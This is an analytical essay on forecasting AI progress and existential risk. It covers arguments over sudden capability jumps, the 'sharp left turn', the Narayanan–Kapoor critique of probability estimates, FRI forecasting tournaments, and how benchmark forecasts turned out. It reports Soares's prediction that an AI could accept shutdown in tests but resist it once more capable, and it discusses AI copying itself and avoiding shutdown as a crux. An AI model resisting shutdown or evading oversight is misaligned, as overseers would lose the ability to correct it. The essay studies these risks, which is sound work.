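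Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier, though he offers Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases as exceptions. In the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*, one reader doubts that anyone would discover the brain's core algorithm in the next decade if language models stop improving, because neuroscience is an old field and has not found it. Another replies that experiments have only recently become affordable. A training run with roughly as many operations as a human brain performs in a lifetime costs about $200,000, and should cost about $30,000 in five years. Even the second reader thinks that such reasons alone should not put the chance of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a human mind, above about 25% within ten years.

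Gradualists reply that a simple idea can still take a long time to get working. According to one response to *Foom and Doom 1*, a thirty-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet developing them took many years of research. Engineers could probably also combine a new method with existing language models, or train it partly by imitation, as they train language models now. Its early versions would then be useful, and the gains would come in stages.

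Byrnes has at least made a falsifiable claim. He says language models will never do certain things, such as found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help, and he expects the question to be settled quite soon. In a later *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that whether this makes human-level AI remote depends on how new the method has to be. His list of landmark discoveries includes the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024.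 If LeCun is right, forecasters can't use the rate of progress in language models to predict when a replacement will arrive.

### Abilities outside the tests

Researchers can extend trends only for the abilities they have measured. Yudkowsky told Christiano that the fatal technology might make no great difference on existing tasks but improve much faster on others that few people cared about at the time. Even if no test has shown an ability, some system may have it, unless the tests cover every ability that matters.

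In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI begins to work well in fields far from anything in its training, and masters subjects such as bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. His precedent is human evolution, since people reached the moon with brains that had evolved for other problems. Curves tracking the animal kingdom's airspeed, altitude or cargo capacity would have bent sharply once humans built machines. Soares stresses that humans did this without recursive self-improvement, since they cannot redesign their own minds.

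Soares also predicts that good behaviour will not carry over to the new fields. He argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately, because accurate thinking has one underlying structure, but that no similar structure leads the system to adopt the goals its makers intended. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans became intelligent enough to understand this and still use contraception. He therefore expects that a system could answer moral questions well and let people switch it off in every test, yet resist shutdown after its abilities had spread.

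*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes the precedent, arguing that evolution's leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Soares himself mentions one possible reason, that humans pulled ahead because they invented culture, and nothing that arises inside an existing culture can do the same. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes also presents the opposite case, that good behaviour generalises further than ability. He attributes the dispute partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic himself.

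Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky is more useful for forecasting. He thinks anything that helped with general problem-solving would also help with what people already do with machine learning, so it would show up in their results. To check this, researchers could wait until a model has finished training, write tests in fields its developers had not targeted, and see whether its capability index predicts the scores. A score far above its prediction would be evidence of hidden abilities, and many accurate predictions would make them less likely. But the tests would cover only the fields somebody thought to include, and an attacker or an AI could do harm with an ability in just one field that was left out.

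### Knowing the end but not the date

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments does not require a jump in capability. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional, which can be true even if nobody knows when someone will build it. Yudkowsky (2017) had already drawn this distinction in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, saying that people can sometimes work out what a big development will lead to, but can rarely predict its timing with confidence more than a year or two ahead.

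A reader's comment on the essay offers a model in which someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls immediately before the 1. A 1 is 99% likely to appear within 90 rolls, but the earlier rolls give no warning of it. If AI progress were like this, a forecaster could be nearly certain of the outcome, but past progress would give no evidence about when it would happen.

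Yudkowsky's historical cases show experts in roughly that position. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that the estimate felt the same to the person making it whether it was right or wrong. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because the date depends on what the best-informed team knows, and outsiders don't know what that team knows.

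To explain what would persuade people to act, Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. In his view, a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it works because everyone who hears it knows that everyone else knows about the danger. He predicts that nothing will do the same for AGI. Each sign will be open to dispute, and leading scientists will keep saying that AGI is decades away until somebody builds it. If he is right, a lack of expert agreement that danger is near is only weak evidence that it is far away.

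The best reply is that AI researchers now have a measured record, which the Wrights lacked. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. Today a forecaster could answer from METR's data. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years, from 16 hours to about a thousand, or half a working year. The forecaster could therefore be fairly confident that AI will not, by then, complete alone a project that would take a person ten years. That is a real improvement on the panel's silence, but it depends on the trend continuing and doesn't cover unmeasured abilities.

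Gradualists can also question whether the outcome is fixed. Unlike rolls of a die, one AI's failure can affect the next AI, because people who see the failure can make changes. Yudkowsky doubts they will change enough. He expects institutions careless enough to ignore a foreseeable danger to also mishandle the first clear sign of it, which he calls the law of continued failure. In 2021 he gave the slow response to Covid as an example. Soares is less fatalistic about the technical problem. He considers it an ordinary scientific problem that humanity could solve if more people worked on the hard parts. A method of controlling AI that kept working as systems became much more capable than their operators would be strong evidence against the predicted outcome, whatever the route to it.

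### Testing the argument before the event

Christiano complained in the 2021 exchange that Yudkowsky claimed vindication after each surprise but would not say beforehand what to expect. One such surprise was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which Yudkowsky saw as a break in the trend. When the two discussed it again with Cotra a few days later, Christiano still thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump. He also argued that if a prototype could end the world out of nowhere, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes come out of nowhere too.

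Yudkowsky disagreed because he thought regulation would keep most such products off the market. He said scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but permission to sell it takes years. He expects world output to stay on trend until the world abruptly ends. This view is coherent, but it means that economic data, the most convenient measure of whether AI matters, can't be used to test it. He also couldn't collect on a bet that the world will end, and the two men finished the conversation without agreeing on a bet.

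Yudkowsky answered that both of them extend straight lines when they predict the near future, so they disagree mainly about the end. If both theories predict smooth progress until the last months, then smooth progress before then favours neither, and the sceptic can't count it as a refutation.

But the two theories probably do not make exactly the same predictions. Suppose gradualism gives a 95% chance of no startling jump in any given year, and the rival view gives 80%. After five years without a jump, the odds have shifted towards gradualism by a factor of $(0.95/0.80)^5$, or about 2.4. Someone who started at even odds would now give the rival view about a 30% chance, which is a substantial drop but still far too high to rule that view out.

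Soares anticipates the objection that his view is unfalsifiable. He admits that the view has an "inconvenient property": people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says two things might change his mind: a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass some impressive level of ability without a sharp left turn. He cannot say in advance what that level is, which makes the second condition harder to test.

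*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) had earlier proposed a more rigorous approach, in which each side would write down a formal curve for how much more ability a given investment in intelligence yields, and state which curves it thinks history has already ruled out. Such a model could be refuted by the record of human evolution or of chess programs, before any catastrophe occurred. In practice, the two sides have argued case by case. In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky thought that this result, if true, flatly contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI, though he had also volunteered another result as a small piece of evidence on Christiano's side.

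### From a failed exclusion to a probability

Yudkowsky described his own scenarios to Christiano as "non-ruled-out models" and offered them as counterexamples to the inference that smooth progress in technology implies smooth effects on the world. A counterexample shows that the inference is invalid, but the effects may still be smooth, and a scenario is not likely just because nobody has ruled it out.

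Whether a forecast can rule out a dangerous capability depends on how likely a radically new method is to appear and how likely that method is to produce the capability. No trend can supply these numbers. Suppose the trend gives the capability a 0.1% chance of arriving by some date if methods stay roughly as they are. Suppose a radically new method has a 10% chance of appearing by then and, if it appears, a 20% chance of producing the capability in time. The total is about 2.1%, which is too high to rule out the capability at the 1% level. If the chance of a new method is only 1%, the total falls to about 0.3%, which is low enough.

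Showing that a jump is possible refutes only a claim of zero probability. But anyone who claims a probability below 1% must give a reason to think that jumps, new methods and unmeasured abilities are rare enough, and the smoothness of one curve is not sufficient. The same uncertainty affects forecasts that disaster will come soon. A forecast that extends the time-horizon trend to a superhuman coder in 2027 depends on that trend as much as a reassuring forecast does, and an unforeseeable new method gives no grounds for choosing a year. Soares puts the chance that AGI kills everyone very high, and rejects the argument that even a tiny chance would justify the effort. His confidence comes from his theory of how minds acquire goals, which could be wrong even if he is right about the limits of extrapolation.

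## The case that no estimate is reliable enough either way

Soares puts the chance that AI kills everyone very high, and the podcast host Prakash Narayanan puts it at zero. Other people think nobody has grounds for either estimate. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan (not the podcast host) and Sayash Kapoor, give the fullest version of this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They use *existential risk* mainly to mean the chance that AI causes human extinction.

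Their standard is that a government restricting what people may do has to give reasons a reasonable sceptic could accept. They don't mind if academics or companies forecast extinction, and ask only whether any existing figure could persuade such a sceptic. They think a figure could do that only if it came from past frequencies, a theory, or a forecaster whose judgement had earned trust.

### Where a probability could come from

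An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers. Using a different set of records might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Tetlock's example is Greece possibly leaving the euro, which a forecaster could treat as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record than such political events are. Forecasters have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps to estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The earlier calculation from failed doomsday predictions had the same problem, since it gave one in six or one in a thousand depending on which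 cases the reference class included.

A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extend the relation between size and frequency to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Theories about AI are much weaker. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as many computations as a human brain, and then assume how many the brain performs. Even if both assumptions are correct, they only help predict when AI will reach that level.

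The remaining basis for a forecast is judgement, and someone with an excellent record might deserve trust without being able to explain a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction, and that a forecaster's record hardly reflects errors about rare events. To illustrate the second point, they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so reports a one-in-a-million event as one in a hundred.

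This floor, ε = 1%, affects only a fraction ε of the events. On those events it lowers the forecaster's *logarithmic score*, the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, by about ε. The average score over all forecasts therefore falls by about ε², or 0.0001, whereas luck changes each score by a few tenths. The effect of luck on an average of *N* forecasts shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the honest forecaster's advantage becomes visible only when *N* is around $1/\varepsilon^4$, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes around a trillion forecasts.

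These totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so one may get an easier set. If they answered the same questions, most of this luck would cancel out. On the same assumptions, about a hundred thousand questions would then be enough, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. Someone could conceivably run a tournament like that, but the questions could not be about human extinction, so it would still be unclear whether the winner's skill applied to extinction.

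Logarithmic scoring heavily penalizes forecasters who give a very low probability to something that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it zero. Anyone unsure whether a risk is 1% or one in a million is therefore safer saying 1%, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this inflates published estimates. They also suspect that people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting.

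Narayanan and Kapoor don't extend these objections to ordinary forecasts of AI progress, because forecasters can build a track record on questions whose answers can soon be checked. When they republished the essay in October 2026, they added a preface noting that Narayanan advises a forecasting panel on AI, and that existential risk forecasts differ in lacking a "validated model or method". They worry instead that the answers to questions about AI progress may not matter much. In 2024, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which made the answer nearly useless for policy.

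### How far the estimates diverge

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together 80 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI and other dangers. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, so for the later dates FRI rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called *reciprocal scoring*.

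The table gives median estimates of the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 2022 figures come from a summary that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The 2026 figures come from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports the estimates of the panel that Narayanan advises. The panel's experts gave separate estimates for slow progress up to 2030, where AI is still only a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where AI at least equals the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

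| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If a probability below 1% is low enough to rule out this event, someone who trusts the superforecasters of 2022 can rule it out up to 2050, but someone who trusts the experts can do so only up to 2030. The estimates for extinction differ even more in the short run. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but their median for 2030 is 0.02%, two hundred times the superforecasters' 0.0001%.

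*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict other participants' answers, didn't settle who was right either. The people who scored best tended to give lower estimates of the danger, which might mean they were better forecasters. But Hadshar points out that the superforecasters outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who often discuss forecasts together.

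Surveys can give higher figures still. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore surveys that only collect numbers from researchers and publish the totals, because nobody can examine the reasoning behind those numbers.

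The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times, concludes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, so she does not treat every estimate as equally worthless. Disagreement on this scale shows that many forecasters are badly wrong, but some could still be right.

Tim Harford argues instead that even an accurate forecast can be unhelpful. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew the chance of extinction was 2% would still not know what to guard against.

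### Eight weeks looking for a crux

FRI then tried to find out why the two sides disagreed. In April and May 2023 it ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). It recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent and had to summarise the opponent's view before looking for possible cruxes.

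A *crux* here is a question, usually one that will be resolved by 2030, whose answer should change someone's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

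The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a negative one would reassure the others. Yet for a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

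This is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* a positive answer to the crux. A person whose beliefs are consistent must satisfy

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U\mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U\mid \text{not } C)$$

which means that today's estimate is the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose a sceptic at 1% and a worried person at 25% both give *C* a 20% chance. A positive answer would move them to 3.4% and 45%, and a negative one to 0.4% and 20%. The gap is 24 points now and would become either 41.6 or 19.6, which also average 24 points. The same is true whenever two people agree on the chance of *C* and the more worried one remains more worried after either answer. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about what the test will find, and in the 2022 tournament the two sides had often agreed about the near future.

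The change could therefore still be large if something surprising happens, even though the expected change is about one point. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a few more years of tests will settle the argument, especially because the two groups wanted different evidence. The worried participants mostly asked about alignment research, while the sceptics mostly asked about lethal technology and AI systems that harmfully sought power.

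The groups agreed about one milestone in capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median worried participant gave 88%. But the groups disagreed about how long AI would take to become far more capable than humans in every relevant field. Better forecasts of AI progress could help with that question, but not with the others that divided them. The sceptics expected dangerous goals to be rarer, killing everyone to be harder and society to respond better. They also generally assumed that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

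The sceptics' and the worried group's estimates were much closer over a longer period. The median probability that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years, such as a halving of the population or widespread misery, was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. So even the sceptics' estimates rule out catastrophe only for a limited time.

### Why people still want numbers

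Molly Hickman, who worked on both FRI projects, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who refuse to give a probability still rely on one. When they suggest that the risk may be "negligible", a reader cannot tell whether they mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. She also thinks numbers make people accountable. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, commentators contradicted one another. The Metaculus forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% on 11 February, and anyone could later check it against the outcome.

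That example supports the kind of forecast that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept. Another of her examples works better, partly by accident. She imagines someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to an AI cyberattack that cuts off America's electricity for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. Those numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already amounts to one in a hundred thousand, so the person's present estimate should be at least ten times higher than stated. Nobody could have found the mistake if she had written "very unlikely" and "more worried". Checking for consistency can expose a bad estimate even when nobody can check it against events, although a consistent estimate can still be wrong.

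A reader's comment on the original essay makes the more damaging objection that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies increase it. They can reply that judging the direction of an effect takes less knowledge than judging its size. They still need an argument for the direction, though, and their opponents can demand the same justification for it that Narayanan and Kapoor demand for probabilities.

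Narayanan and Kapoor give a better answer when they recommend that governments choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Pandemic preparedness is one such policy. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they cite a 2019 report that put its cost at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and argue that the spending is justified even without superintelligence. They also accept expected-benefit calculations for biological threats, but reject them for existential risk from AI. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* similarly argues for examining how a disaster would happen, because the useful precautions are usually less sweeping than either side supposes.

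But such policies may not be enough if the risk is high. The reader who objected to the essay would also require a policy to help in that case, but better pandemic defences might do little against an AI that could seize power by other means. If the only effective measure has serious drawbacks, as an international agreement to slow AI development would, a government has to judge whether the danger justifies them, even if it doesn't put a number on the risk.

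### Who has to prove what

When nobody can establish the probability of catastrophe, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want to restrict AI. They set aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger, because advocates use high estimates to justify limits on freedom. They add that low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to justify restrictive policies. Their position partly reflects their view, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), that AI is more like electricity or the internet than a new species.

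The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, rejects the idea that governments can treat "speculative risk" as a separate, low-priority category. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late. Governments that always wait for such evidence could therefore act too late when the danger is real.

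Some people treat uncertainty about the risk as a reason to act. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be and the stakes were high. He notes that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Gowers's figure is finite, but it depends on the assumed 0.1%. If the institute reduced the chance by only a thousandth as much, the same calculation would give about eight thousand lives.

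Many low estimates already assume that people will take precautions. Another reader of the essay points out that scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, then consider how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Some participants in the FRI collaboration lowered their estimates because governments had begun to respond. If a government cited those estimates as a reason to stop responding, it would remove part of the basis for them.

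If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody can rule out an extreme scenario by estimating its probability directly, because "below 1%" is as much an existential risk estimate as "above 10%". The exclusion chain partly avoids this problem because it starts from a forecast that some capability will not arrive by a given date, and they allow forecasts of that kind. But it also assumes that catastrophe is impossible without that capability. No validated theory supports that assumption, so their objection applies to it. A sceptic who accepts their argument therefore can't claim that trend data have shown the danger to be small, though they can still say that nobody has shown it to be large.

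When an estimate of danger can't be verified, what governments should do depends on the rule they adopt. A drug company has to satisfy a regulator that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, whereas most software can be sold unless somebody shows that it is harmful. Given the same estimate, the drug rule would keep a new AI system off the market, and the software rule would let its developer release it.

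## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor accept ordinary forecasts of AI progress because people can check them within a few years. Enough of these forecasts have now reached their target dates to give some idea of how reliable they are. When forecasts are used to rule out catastrophe, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. Someone who expects a dangerous capability later than it arrives will set *p* in the exclusion chain too low and may rule out a scenario that is still quite possible, while someone who expects it too early only misses a chance to rule something out.

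### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. He asked them to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two best-known benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level.

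Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. The forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the best score was about 68%. Both scores were far out in the tails of the forecasters' predictions. Performance also improved somewhat faster than they expected on a video understanding benchmark, but more slowly on a benchmark that tests whether image recognition can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

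The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt had found that forecast surprisingly bold, but the record passed 50% three years early. He had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the 2026 record would be above 50.3%.

The first year's miss looks so large partly by coincidence. A model called Minerva's result of 50.3% was published on the day the question closed. The record the day before was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic if the question had closed then. But the three-year error in the date doesn't depend on which day the question closed.

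Hypermind's interface also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, a contestant who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that even without the limit, the MATH result would very likely have exceeded his 95th percentile. Another commenter thought a wider range had been justified from the start, because researchers had tried few models on MATH and scores on an older language benchmark had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

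In July 2022, Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at his 66th, so neither surprised him much. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranks Metaculus about level with himself and puts Hypermind last, because the MMLU result was again far outside Hypermind's range. He admits that two questions are a small sample. His published reasoning gives a little more evidence of how good his forecasts were, since he had listed most of the causes of the improvement in advance, though he forgot that larger models would also have more training data.

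### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the estimates of catastrophe in the previous section, also included questions about the near future. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI benchmarks or contests. For those four, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

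| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a language benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. In the first round, before most of them had taken account of Minerva, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% in 2024, but it passed that level in 2023.

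These four questions favour the experts less strongly than they seem to, because a better language model tends to improve all four results at once. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply the probabilities in each column, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. In the opposite extreme, where a single cause settled every question, the four together would provide no more evidence than one, and the ratio for the Olympiad question is less than four.

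Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, and both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which made the rule more accurate.

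### Looking one year ahead

Forecasters did better on 2025. The newsletter AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress, what would happen by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The survey's organisers updated some starting values after OpenAI announced its o3 model, so the table gives both the original and updated values.

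| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
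| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Of the five benchmark forecasts, two were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest error, on Cybench, is also the most relevant to ruling out catastrophe, because breaking into computers is a dangerous ability in itself. The same forecasters doubted that models could give much help to non-experts, and gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical and biological danger from "medium" to "high", which it did. A company's rating reflects its own caution as well as what its models can do, so the higher rating is weaker evidence of ability than a test score.

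The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when its survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

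These medians are close to what the old trend implied. The 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by 31 December if it doubled every seven months, and to about 6.4 hours if it doubled every four. AI made nearly all the progress the panel expected for the year within three weeks. The experts were even more cautious about the longer run. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, but it would get there in September 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months.

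Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had tried to allow for faster progress than the long-run trend. In January 2026, when the best 50% time horizon was about five hours, she predicted 24 hours by December, with a 60% chance of a value between 15 and 40. The trend implied somewhat less than 20. In March, after a new model scored about 12 hours, she judged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her prediction was already much too conservative. However, the confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than her 60% range. The result suggests that she was too cautious, but the measurement is too imprecise to score the forecast.

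Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has made errors in both directions. He found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and thought AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by the summer. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reported that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. For 2026, according to the blogger Zvi, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, or as high as 3. This comparison is provisional, because Anthropic withheld much of the evidence and OpenAI found only a small increase at its own company.

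### *AI 2027*, graded by its authors

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual with predicted progress on each measure, and puts the overall pace at about 65% of that predicted. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, while its market valuation grew more slowly than predicted.

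The overall grade depends on some arguable choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their original graph of coding time horizons contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the faulty graph predicted, and 104% as fast as predicted by a central version of the model they had meant to plot.

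The scenario predicted superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The authors adjusted this to mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. If the 65% estimate is right, the forecast was off by two or three years, which would make little difference to someone trying to rule out catastrophe before 2035.

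The dates in the AI 2027 scenario were never a fixed estimate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they were similar to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo's dates then moved later, and by the end of 2026 they had moved earlier again.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI that outperforms the best programmers | March 2027 in the scenario, with a later median |
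| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
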